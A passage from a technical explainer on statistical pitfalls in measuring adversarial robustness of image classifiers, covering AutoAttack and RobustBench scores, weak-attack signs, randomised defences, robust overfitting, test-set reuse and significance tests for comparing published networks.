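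Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks they tested under ℓ∞ perturbations with ε = 8/255, the median reduction was 4.0 points. That is eight times the largest standard error a score on 10,000 images can have. (Some of the inventors had used fewer images, so a little of the difference is sampling error.)

The reductions also varied widely. Robust accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, and from 58.6% to 29.35% for a network from *Bilateral Adversarial Training*. The second network was 11.6 points ahead in the reported figures but 14.7 points behind under AutoAttack.

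AutoAttack's own randomness adds almost nothing to these errors, as the individual results of the four-seed test by Croce and colleagues show:

| Test set and threat model | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation over seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 62.82% | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 78.80% | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 28.84% | 0.018 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 25.31% | 0.010 |

For the CIFAR-100 network, the standard error from the choice of images is 0.45 points, about 25 times the variation between seeds. The small variation between seeds shows only that the attack is repeatable, since an attack that missed the same thousand images every time would have a standard deviation of zero.

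Software versions can affect accuracy more than seeds do. Croce and colleagues found that the clean accuracy of the same ImageNet network varied by up to 0.16 points, or eight of the 5,000 images, between releases of PyTorch and torchvision. This difference is larger than the gap in robust accuracy between the top two ImageNet entries. The researchers suspect that the libraries resize images slightly differently, and they fixed the versions for their evaluations.

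### The worst case for each image

An image is robust only if it survives every attack, so an evaluator who runs several attacks has to combine their results image by image. In this invented example, 1 means that the image survived.

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
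| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share surviving | 60% | 40% | 60% | 20% |

Attack 2 is the strongest single attack, and the model still classifies 40% of the images correctly under it. The robust accuracy is 20%, because attack 1 succeeded on image C, where attack 2 failed. Averaging accuracy over the three attacks would give 53%, which is not an estimate of robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues list this averaging among the shortcomings of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

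Writing z_ia for the outcome of attack a on image i, the general rule is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a z_{ia}\;\le\;\min_a\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_{ia}$$

Accuracy under all the attacks combined equals accuracy under the best single attack only if that attack breaks every image that any of the others breaks. For the network from *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, the best single attack was FAB, which left an accuracy of 31.19%. All four attacks together left 29.35%, so the other three broke 184 images that FAB had missed. For Mądry and colleagues' network, the difference was 24 images.

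McNemar's test also needs the combined outcome. If the results are in an array with one row per attack and one column per image, `outcomes.min(axis=0)` computes it for each image. Restarts of one attack on a deterministic network are combined the same way, because a single success proves that the image is not robust.

### Signs of a weak attack

Since β is unknown, evaluators look for results that a strong attack could not produce. For example, a black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs, should not beat a strong white-box attack, which has the same information and more. Croce and colleagues noticed the problem with the k-winners-take-all network when Square Attack, a black-box attack, lowered the network's score by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks had finished. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points.

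RobustBench shows that warning on the k-winners-take-all and SODEF entries but on none of the three MeanSparse entries, so a missing warning is weak evidence that the score is right.

Uesato and colleagues used a gradient-free attack, SPSA, to check results from gradient-based attacks. SPSA changes all the pixels at once in random directions and estimates the gradient from the resulting changes in loss. Under this attack, the robust accuracy of PixelDefend, a purification defence for CIFAR-10, fell from 75% to below 10%, and that of a denoising defence for ImageNet fell from 75% to zero. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network stayed at about 47%.

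When a defence adds a component to an existing network, evaluators can also compute perturbations on the original network and try them on the defended version. This transfer attack takes little compute, and it showed that SODEF was less robust than reported. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the two networks may have different weaknesses.

The method an attack uses to compute gradients can also change the result of a comparison. Some defences run so many steps that storing them all for an exact gradient takes too much memory. The adjoint method avoids this by using a numerical solver, but the solver's errors can make the gradient inaccurate. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested the defence SODEF on a network that scored 53.69% without it. SODEF appeared to raise the score to 57.76% when the attack used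 the adjoint method, but exact gradients gave 49.28%, so the defence had made the network less robust.

Raising ε can reveal a weak attack without a second attack for comparison. At ε = 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic network gives this grey image a single label, which is correct for only 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. True robust accuracy at this ε is therefore at most 10%, and if the accuracy measured under an attack is higher, the attack has missed successful perturbations.

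An evaluator can also add iterations and restarts until the score stops falling. This is necessary but not sufficient, because a flat curve may only mean that the attack is stuck. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven step sizes, and its loss tended to level off below what Auto-PGD reached.

Only a proof can put an upper limit on β. One CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, so AutoAttack missed at most 40 of the 10,000 images. To cover both sampling error and β, we can take the interval from the lower end of the proven score's 95% interval to the upper end of the attacked score's, which is 31.3% to 33.6%. This provable robustness comes with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

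### Randomised defences

The outcome of a randomised defence such as DiffPure can change from one attempt to the next, so "correct under every allowed perturbation" has no single meaning for it. This is one reason RobustBench excludes such defences.

Write f(x, ω) for the prediction when the defence's random draws are ω. If the attacker has to choose the perturbation without knowing ω, robust accuracy is

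$$R_{\text{secret}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\Pr_{\omega}\big(f(x+\delta,\omega)=y\big)\Big]$$

If the attacker knows the draws in advance, for instance because the random seed has leaked, the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each ω:

$$R_{\text{known}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\omega}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf 1\{f(x+\delta,\omega)=y\}\Big]$$

R_known can never exceed R_secret, and it may be far lower. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured both for a purification defence on CIFAR-10. The defence scored 47.27% when the attacker did not know the noise (R_secret) and 16.80% when the attacker did (R_known).

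A third option, randomised smoothing, takes a majority vote over many draws. In its ideal form the prediction is deterministic again, so the ordinary definition applies. A vote over a finite number of draws only approximates this ideal form.

Researchers disagree about whether randomness gives real protection or only confuses attacks. Liu and colleagues argue that it gives some real protection. They optimised one perturbation against 128 known sets of noise at once, and it raised the loss much less than a perturbation optimised for a single known set. In their view, a purification defence depends mainly on its randomness and removes little of the perturbation. Its robustness under the first definition may then be real, but only while the attacker cannot predict the noise.

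To estimate R_secret, an evaluator has to classify each perturbed image several times and average the results before taking the minimum over attacks. Croce and Hein do this with five runs. If an evaluator instead counted an image as broken after one failure in any run, chance misclassifications would count as successful attacks, and the score would be too low.

AutoAttack's version for randomised defences had a flaw with the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues found that it accepted a perturbed image as adversarial if the defence misclassified it once. Suppose the defence classifies one perturbed image correctly 90% of the time, while a better perturbation would reduce this to 20%. If the defence happens to misclassify the first image in the single check, the program keeps that image and stops searching. The defence usually classifies the saved image correctly after that, so the attack appears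 to have failed.

Liu and colleagues corrected the program so that it classifies each candidate 20 times and keeps the candidate with the lowest accuracy. They tested three purification defences under two threat models on CIFAR-10. The scores fell by 0.6 to 10.9 points, and the largest drop was from 57.81% to 46.88%.

DiffPure's scores on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations depend heavily on the attack. Most attacks in the table average the gradient over several random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT).

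| Evaluation of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, PGD with EoT, adjoint gradient | 74.38% |
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Liu and colleagues, AutoAttack before the correction | 62.11% |
| Liu and colleagues, corrected AutoAttack | 56.25% |
| Liu and colleagues, PGD with 20 steps and 10 draws | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues, PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws | 48.93% |
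| Lee and Kim, PGD with EoT, direct gradient | 46.84% |

Lee and Kim obtained the highest and lowest figures with the same kind of attack and changed only how they computed the gradient. For the lowest figure, they used a version of the purification process with fewer denoising steps so that they could compute the gradient directly.

These evaluations used 512 or 1,024 images and have standard errors of about 1.5 to 2.2 points. The choice of images cannot explain the 27.5-point range in scores. At 46.84%, DiffPure would be well behind the adversarially trained networks it beat in the original comparison.

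### Unequal test conditions

A comparison of two networks is also biased if their tests differ. Seven entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, including TRADES, are marked as evaluated with ε = 0.031 instead of 8/255. Since 0.031 is about 7.9/255, the maximum allowed perturbation is about 1.2% smaller.

Testing at ε = 7.9/255 instead of 8/255 has a small but not negligible effect on the score. The accuracy of the TRADES network falls from 84.92% at ε = 0 to 53.08% at 7.9/255, an average of about 4 points for each 1/255. If it keeps falling at this rate, moving to 8/255 would lower it by another 0.4 points. The network two places below TRADES scores 52.84% at 8/255. This gap of 0.24 points is smaller than the estimated 0.4-point effect, so the order might be reversed if both networks were tested at the same ε.

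Using different attacks for the two networks is usually worse. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reported 58% for its network, and *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* reported 57.4%. Under AutoAttack the scores are 53.42% and 54.92%. Anyone who compared the reported figures would have chosen the less robust network, and the 1.5-point gap under AutoAttack is significant even in the unpaired test. The same problem arises when a paper gives its own method's accuracy under plain PGD and copies a rival's AutoAttack score from the leaderboard. For Mądry and colleagues' network, the reported score and the AutoAttack score differed by 3 points.

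Attacks with identical settings can still test two networks unequally. AutoAttack was a strong test of the original networks used in MeanSparse, but with the same settings it was a weaker test after the MeanSparse operator was added. A fair comparison uses the strongest available attack on each network, which may mean using an adaptive attack on only one of them.

Another mismatch comes from the denominator. Many papers on attacks report a success rate, the share of images on which the attack changes a correct prediction to a wrong one. They leave out the images that the network misclassified from the start. Robust accuracy includes those images as failures, so the conversion is

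$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{success rate})$$

For TRADES, the success rate is 37.5%. A reader who subtracts this from 100% gets 62.5%, which is 9.4 points too high.

The two measures can also rank networks differently, as three entries from RobustBench show:

| Paper | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* | 92.23% | 66.56% | 27.8% |
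| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | 88.74% | 66.10% | 25.5% |
| *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* | 44.73% | 32.64% | 27.0% |

The verifiably robust network looks slightly better than the network in the first row when judged by success rate, although it is robust on fewer than half as many images. This is because it misclassifies most of the difficult images before the attack starts, and the success rate excludes those images.

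Success rates also make the statistics harder. Each network's rate is computed over a different set of images, and the sets differ in size, so McNemar's test does not apply directly. If the paper gives clean accuracy on the same test images, converting the success rates back to robust accuracy gives every network the same denominator, but McNemar's test still needs the outcome for every image. Some papers count images that were misclassified before the attack as successes, in which case the success rate is 100% minus robust accuracy.

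### Wrong labels and invalid images

Test labels are sometimes wrong. If an image of a cat has the label "dog", a network that robustly predicts "cat" gets no credit. Suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong and that the network almost never predicts those wrong labels under attack. Its measured robust accuracy is then

$$p_{\text{measured}}\approx(1-e)\,p$$

If 1% of the test labels are wrong, a network with a true robust accuracy of 70% would score 69.3%. This loss of 0.7 points is larger than the standard error for 10,000 images, and a larger test set does not reduce it.

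Label errors distort the comparison between two networks much less than they distort each network's accuracy. Both networks fail on the mislabelled images, so these images mostly drop out of the paired test, and the gap shrinks only by the factor 1 − e, where e is the fraction of images that are mislabelled. A true difference of 0.38 points would be measured as 0.376. The exception is a network that has learned the labelling errors, perhaps because the training data contain the same ones, since the test would count its mistakes as correct.

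The attack itself can also make a label wrong. Robust accuracy assumes that an allowed perturbation never changes what the image shows. Croce and colleagues take their values of ε from earlier work, which chose them so that the true class should stay the same. On a small or blurry image this may not hold. (In the toy example by Zhang and colleagues it fails at every point, which is why the ideal classifier scores zero there.)

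If a perturbed image no longer shows its original class, a network is right to change its prediction, but the evaluator records a failure. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the top CIFAR-10 entry, raises this problem for real images and includes a human evaluation.

If an attacker could do this to a share v of the test images, no network that follows the true class could score above 1 − v. If v were 5% and the top network failed on all those images, its score of 73.71% would become 77.6% when computed only on the images where the test is valid.

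Invalid images can distort a comparison more than wrong labels do. If a perturbation changes an image's true class, a network that still predicts the original label is marked correct, while one that predicts the new class is marked wrong. Each network is also tested on its own perturbations, so an image may be valid for one network and invalid for the other.

An evaluator can check for both problems by having people label the images without seeing the recorded class. In a paired comparison of two networks, people need to label only the images on which the networks disagree, in both the original and perturbed versions, because the other images do not affect the gap.

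## Choosing the best of many models on one test set

Suppose a group trains ten networks that all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, tests them on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and reports the highest score. That score is the highest only by chance, so on average it exceeds 50%. The size of the excess depends on how many networks the group tried and how often they disagree.

### The expected excess of the best score

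The part of the chance error that all the networks share, because they face the same images, has no influence on which of them wins. The other part belongs to each network alone. The gap between two equally good networks has a variance of d/n, and each network contributes half of it, so a network's own part has a standard deviation of √(d/2n). The expected excess of the best of K equally good networks is then

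$$e_K\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

where e_K is the average of the highest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two networks, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. The table gives the excess in percentage points for 10,000 test images, assuming that every pair of networks disagrees at the same rate.

| Networks tried | d = 5% | d = 10% | d = 20% | Independent errors at 50% accuracy |
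|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.25 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of networks. Going from 10 networks to 100 raises it by only 63%. It grows much faster as the test set shrinks. On 512 images with d = 10%, the best of 10 equally good networks scores 1.5 points too high on average.

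If the networks really differ, the one with the best score is usually better than average as well as luckier. Suppose the scores of ten runs of one training method have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and d = 10%. The best run scores about 0.46 points above the average of the ten. In the normal approximation, 0.21 points of this lead come from a real advantage of that network and 0.26 from luck. Someone who downloads the network gets the 0.21-point advantage. Retraining with the same method gives no advantage on average, so reporting the best score as the method's accuracy overstates it by the whole 0.46 points.

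### Checkpoints and robust overfitting

Even a single training run produces many networks to choose from, because researchers usually save a checkpoint after every epoch (one pass through the training images). In ordinary training the last checkpoint tends to be about as good as any, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that in adversarial training it can be worse than an earlier one. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack reached 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped. By the end of training it was 48.6%, even though the training loss had kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried.

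| Dataset and threat model | Best checkpoint | End of training | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

"Best" here means the highest test score at any epoch, and the final score is an average over the last five epochs.

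These differences are far larger than most differences between methods, so comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last doesn't show which method is better. According to Rice and colleagues, something like this happened with TRADES. Its reported robust accuracy of 56.6% came from an early checkpoint that scored well on the test set. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at its best to 49.4%. They then applied early stopping to Mądry and colleagues' older method, PGD training, with the same architecture and attack, and it reached 57.7%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the gains reported for newer methods over plain PGD training.

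Both of those scores come from checkpoints chosen on the test images. To measure the effect of this choice, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set. The checkpoint that did best on the validation set scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score. The formula gives the same 0.2-point difference for six equally good checkpoints that disagree on 5% of the images. This result comes from one run, but it suggests that early stopping raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 8 points, while choosing the checkpoint on the test set adds only a few tenths of a point to the score.

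A validation set of 1,000 images is large enough to detect an 8-point decline in robust accuracy between checkpoints. A single robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points on a set of that size, but all the checkpoints are evaluated on the same images, so at d = 10% the standard error of the gap between two of them is 1.0 point. The set is too small to reliably identify the best of several checkpoints within a point of each other, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference to robust accuracy.

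Robust overfitting is still a problem. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows it on CIFAR-10 for ε between 2/255 and 8/255, though it is much milder at the low end. Some recent papers do what Rice and colleagues recommended. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) attacks validation images with PGD after every epoch and uses the results for early stopping. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) chooses its checkpoint by a PGD attack on validation images and only then runs AutoAttack on the full test set.

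Other work, such as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), reports results for both the checkpoint that did best on a held-out validation set and the last checkpoint. A new training method called BETA performs about as well as its rivals at the best checkpoint and much better at the last one, because it does not suffer from robust overfitting. Readers need both results, since BETA adds little robustness if they can use a validation set to pick a checkpoint, but a lot if they have to train for a fixed number of epochs.

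*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) likewise lists the best and final checkpoints of its own method and four others. Its smallest lead under AutoAttack is 0.40 points, at 48.80%. If the best checkpoint is chosen the same way for every method, the excesses mostly cancel. An excess of 0.2 points in the leading method alone would account for half of that lead.

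### Tuning on the test set, measured

The same question arises for hyperparameters. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect on clean accuracy. For each of eight CIFAR-10 architectures, they trained 30 networks, each with randomly drawn hyperparameters, and recorded each network's accuracy on validation and test images. They then compared the test accuracy of the network that scored highest on the test images with that of the network that scored highest on the validation images. They repeated the whole procedure 30 times with new data splits.

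Tuning on the test images raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the architecture, with an average of 0.12. This was roughly half the standard deviation between repetitions. The effect was small partly because the 30 settings were not equally good. In 48% of the repetitions, the two selection methods gave the same test accuracy, nearly always because the same setting scored highest on both sets of images. On a language task with far fewer examples, the effect was 1.0 to 1.6 points.

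The eight architectures ranked in the same order under both kinds of tuning, and Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set does little harm to a ranking if everyone does it. They would like researchers to disclose it. But their VGG network scored 93.58% when tuned on validation images, just behind a ResNet at 93.61%, and 93.71% when tuned on the test images, so it would have moved ahead if it had been the only network tuned that way.

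The effect is probably larger for robust accuracy, because the standard error of a score near 50% is about twice that of a score near 94%, so chance can raise the highest score by more. Fregonara and colleagues used random search, and they point out that a search that learns from earlier test scores could overfit more.

ImageNet's official test labels are not public, so researchers use the validation images as a test set. Fregonara and colleagues note that the official PyTorch training example evaluates the network on these images after each epoch and keeps the best checkpoint. Anyone who trains a network this way and submits it to RobustBench has already used the test images to choose the checkpoint.

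### Correcting for several comparisons

Selection also affects significance tests. Comparing a method with 20 rivals in a table can mean running 20 tests. If all the methods were equally good and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be 64%.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, m. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next smallest by m − 1, and so on. It stops at the first product above 0.05 and treats that comparison and all later ones as not significant. Both methods keep the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, even when the tests depend on each other, as they do when every method is compared with the same baseline on the same images. Holm's correction finds every difference that Bonferroni's finds and sometimes more, so the only reason to prefer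 Bonferroni's is that it is easier to calculate.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated many published networks with the same attack. The TRADES network had a robust accuracy of 52.6% on CIFAR-10. The next table compares it with the four networks listed directly above it. The p-values are for McNemar's test and assume that each network disagrees with TRADES on 15% of the 10,000 images, the average that Mania and colleagues measured for ordinary ImageNet networks.

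| Network | Robust accuracy | Lead (images) | Uncorrected p | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 56.7% | 410 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| HE | 53.8% | 120 | 0.0019 | 0.0078 | 0.0058 |
| FAT | 53.6% | 100 | 0.0098 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Rice and colleagues' network | 53.5% | 90 | 0.020 | 0.081 | 0.020 |

The lead of Rice and colleagues' network is significant with Holm's correction and not with Bonferroni's. (Two of the four have a larger architecture than TRADES, so this is not a comparison of training methods.)

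The number of tests, m, should include every version that could have ended up in the paper. If a group tries ten variants of its method and tests only the best against a baseline, m is ten. With d = 10% and 10,000 images, the smallest significant gap then rises from 0.62 to 0.89 points. Readers usually can't make this correction, because papers seldom say how many variants their authors discarded. The correction also raises only the gap needed for significance and leaves the winning score biased upward. An unbiased score requires images that weren't used to choose the winner.

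Some claims need no correction:

- If the researchers fixed a single comparison before they saw any test results, there is only one test.
- If they chose among their variants on validation images and tested only the winner, the discarded variants do not count.
- If they claim that a new method beats every one of its rivals, each test must be significant at the 5% level, and that is enough. The claim is false if even one rival is equally good, and the test against that rival gives a false positive at most 5% of the time.

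A claim that a method beats at least one of several rivals needs a correction for multiple comparisons, and so does a table in which readers will look for significant entries.

It can also help to compare the spread of results with the spread expected from equally good networks. Rice and colleagues compared several remedies for robust overfitting on one architecture, each at its best checkpoint. Early stopping alone and cutout, which masks part of each training image, both reached 53.3%. A penalty on large weights (ℓ2 regularisation) reached 53.6%, and mixup, which blends training images, reached 53.7%. These four results span 0.4 points. Four equally good networks with d = 10% would span 0.46 points on average, so chance alone could explain the differences. A fifth remedy, training on additional unlabelled images, reached 59.8%, well outside that range.

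### Whether years of reuse have worn out the test sets

Researchers have tested networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for many years, and the old scores influence how they design new networks. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes this kind of dependence, called adaptivity, as a danger for machine-learning competitions, where teams can submit repeatedly to one fixed set of images.

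In theory, if researchers choose k models without looking at the test results, the largest error among their scores grows like √(log k / n), where n is the number of test images. If they use each result to design the next model, it can grow like √(k/n). An analyst can produce this worst case on a two-class problem by submitting many classifiers that guess at random, keeping those that score above 50%, and taking their majority vote. The vote is no better than chance on new images, but it scores above 50% on the test set because its members were selected for their lucky guesses there. With 100 submissions and 10,000 images, the two rates are about 2 and 10 percentage points, ignoring constant factors.

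Nobody develops networks like that, and the best evidence on what happens in practice comes from new test sets. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018) and ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

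If researchers had fitted their networks to the old images, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones, since their designers had the most test results to learn from. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The order of the networks stayed almost the same, and each point of improvement on the old test set came with more than a point on the new one. They think the new images are slightly harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over 100 Kaggle competitions. It compared the public rankings, which participants could see and respond to, with final rankings on data used only once, and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

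Heavy reuse of test sets has done little damage. One explanation, from *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), is that fitting a test set by trial and error is harder when there are many classes. Mania and colleagues give another, based on how often networks agree.

By the union bound, the probability of at least one large error among k models is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities. For models with 75.6% accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images, the standard error is 0.19 points. An error of at least one point is therefore at least 5.2 standard errors, which has a probability of about one in five million for each model. For up to 257,397 models, these probabilities add up to no more than 5%, so all the scores are within a point of the truth with at least 95% probability, provided that nobody chose the models by their test results.

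The union bound is exact only if no two models have large errors at the same time. Similar models often do, because a test set that happens to be easy or hard for one tends to be so for the others. Adding another similar model therefore uses up less of the allowed 5% chance of a large error. With the agreement that Mania and colleagues measured, the permitted number of models is about four times as high. If they also assume that some images are easy for every model and that the models fail independently on the rest, the number rises to about 100 million. They note that this assumption does not hold exactly, but they think real models probably agree even more than it implies.

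Adaptive choice is harder to cover because the bound must then include every model that researchers might have built if earlier results had been different. The number of such models grows extremely fast, so a limit of 100 million is less generous than it sounds. The calculation makes it less surprising that the ImageNet test set is still reliable, but the new test sets are stronger evidence of this.

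The same arithmetic gives a much weaker guarantee for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. At 50% accuracy on 10,000 images, one point is only two standard errors. A single network has an almost 5% chance of an error that large, so the simple union bound guarantees one-point precision for only one network. For clean accuracy near 94%, the bound would cover nearly 2,000 networks with the same images. For robust accuracy, it covers fewer than 800 even if an error of two points is acceptable.

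### Robust accuracy on new images

None of these studies measured robust accuracy. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses adversarial examples, but only to check whether a network's ordinary test error is reliable. Two other studies did measure robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues attacked RobustBench networks on CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues' new test set, and on two other variants of CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on these datasets correlated highly with robust accuracy on the original images. Li and colleagues object that these 39 networks, which have similar architectures, are too few to rely on. They evaluated 706 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a second replication called CIFAR-10.2 and many other altered datasets. They also found strong linear relationships between robust accuracy on the original and altered data under many of the shifts.

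So large differences in robust accuracy are real in the sense that they reappear on other images, but small ones may not reappear. In Li and colleagues' table, the networks ranked third to seventh have robust accuracies between 67.7% and 66.0% on CIFAR-10. Their average robust accuracies over the altered datasets are all between 42.3% and 42.7%, and the two networks that were the highest of the five on CIFAR-10 are the lowest.

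The table also hints at a pattern that Recht and colleagues looked for and did not find, in which gains on the original test set shrink on new data. The most robust network falls from 70.7% to 44.4%, and the least robust falls from 43.3% to 25.3%. Each point gained on CIFAR-10 therefore comes with only about 0.7 points on the altered data, whereas each point of clean accuracy came with more than one on the replications. Overfitting to the test images would produce such a slope, but so would other things. Artificial corruptions such as fog and blur carry half the weight in the altered-data average, and a more robust network has more accuracy to lose when images become hard to recognise. A fair test would use only the replications and would need many networks, because CIFAR-10.1 has 2,000 images, which gives a single robust accuracy near 50% a standard error of 1.1 points.

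Testing on new images also can't show whether researchers have fitted their defences to AutoAttack, which has stayed the same while they developed new networks against it. MeanSparse, for example, would probably have looked just as good under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.1 as on CIFAR-10.

No published study seems to have measured how much selection on the test set inflates robust accuracy, apart from the 0.2 points in Rice and colleagues' single run. Anyone who has saved the outcome for each image at each checkpoint could measure this without training anything. They would split the test images randomly into two halves, choose the best checkpoint on one half, and subtract its accuracy on the other half from its accuracy on the first. The average difference over many random splits estimates the inflation for a test set half the size, and dividing it by √2 gives a rough figure for the full set.

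## Checking a published results table and reporting your own

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, print a standard error above their results and use it to decide which differences count. Most of the adversarial-training papers discussed so far do neither, so this paper's main results table is a good one to audit.

They fine-tuned Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, using either Mądry and colleagues' loss (AT) or the TRADES loss. They compared five ways of training with each loss. "Base" uses the loss alone. AWP trains against the worst small change to the network's weights, SWA averages the weights over training, and S2O penalises correlations between weights. Their own method, TrH, penalises the curvature of the loss.

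### The overlap rule

Wang and colleagues use the largest standard error that a score on m test images can have, 0.5/√m. This is 0.5 points for CIFAR and 0.22 points, which they round to 0.2, for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They draw an error bar of one standard error on each side of every score and treat a network as roughly equal to the best one if their bars overlap. They therefore treat a gap as a difference only if it is larger than two standard errors, which they give as 1 point on CIFAR and 0.4 on ImageNet (0.45 without the rounding).

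If two networks fail independently, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √2 times that of one score. A gap of twice one score's standard error then has a z-score of 2/√2, or 1.41, and a p-value of 0.16. If two networks are equally robust, a rule that treats gaps of at least this size as significant would give a false positive about 16% of the time, not 5%.

The networks share their test images, however, so a paired test is the right comparison. Two standard errors are 1/√m, and the paired standard error is about √(d/m), where d is again the disagreement rate. The z-score at the threshold is therefore

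$$z=\frac{1/\sqrt m}{\sqrt{d/m}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

for a test set of any size. It equals 1.96 when d is 26%. If the networks disagree more often than that, the overlap rule is more lenient than a paired test at the 5% level, and if they disagree less often, it is stricter. At the 15% that Mania and colleagues measured for ordinary ImageNet networks, z would be 2.58, and the rule would call some significant differences ties.

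The CIFAR half of the table contains eight groups of five networks, and the networks in each group share the same loss, architecture and dataset. Under the rule, the other four networks in each group are compared with the best one. The next table shows how many of these 32 networks count as worse than the best in their group under different tests, using the rounded scores.

| Test | Gap needed (points) | Networks that count as worse |
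|---|---|---|
| One-standard-error bars do not overlap | 1.0 | 14 |
| Unpaired test at the 5% level | 1.30 to 1.35 | 10 |
| Paired test, d = 20% | 0.88 | 16 |
| Paired test, d = 10% | 0.62 | 23 |

Wang and colleagues report that TrH is best or tied for best in all eight groups, and their count is correct under their rule. With a paired test at d = 10%, two of TrH's five ties would become losses.

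The rule also compares every network with the highest score in its group, and that score is partly luck. If five equally robust networks failed independently, the rule would exclude at least one of them from the tie in about 62% of groups. With a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes, it would still do so in about 27%.

### Selected gaps, recomputed

The unpaired test needs only the published accuracies. The last column gives the highest disagreement rate at which the gap would be significant in a paired test.

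| Comparison | Gap (points) | Overlap rule | Unpaired z | p-value | Highest d for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: AWP 62.4%, TrH 61.7% | 0.7 | Tied | 1.02 | 0.31 | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-100: TrH 34.1%, AWP 32.5% | 1.6 | Different | 2.40 | 0.016 | Any |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞: TrH 48.8%, S2O 46.2% | 2.6 | Different | 8.2 | < 0.0001 | Any |
| ImageNet, ℓ2: TrH 47.0%, S2O 46.4% | 0.6 | Different | 1.90 | 0.057 | 47% |

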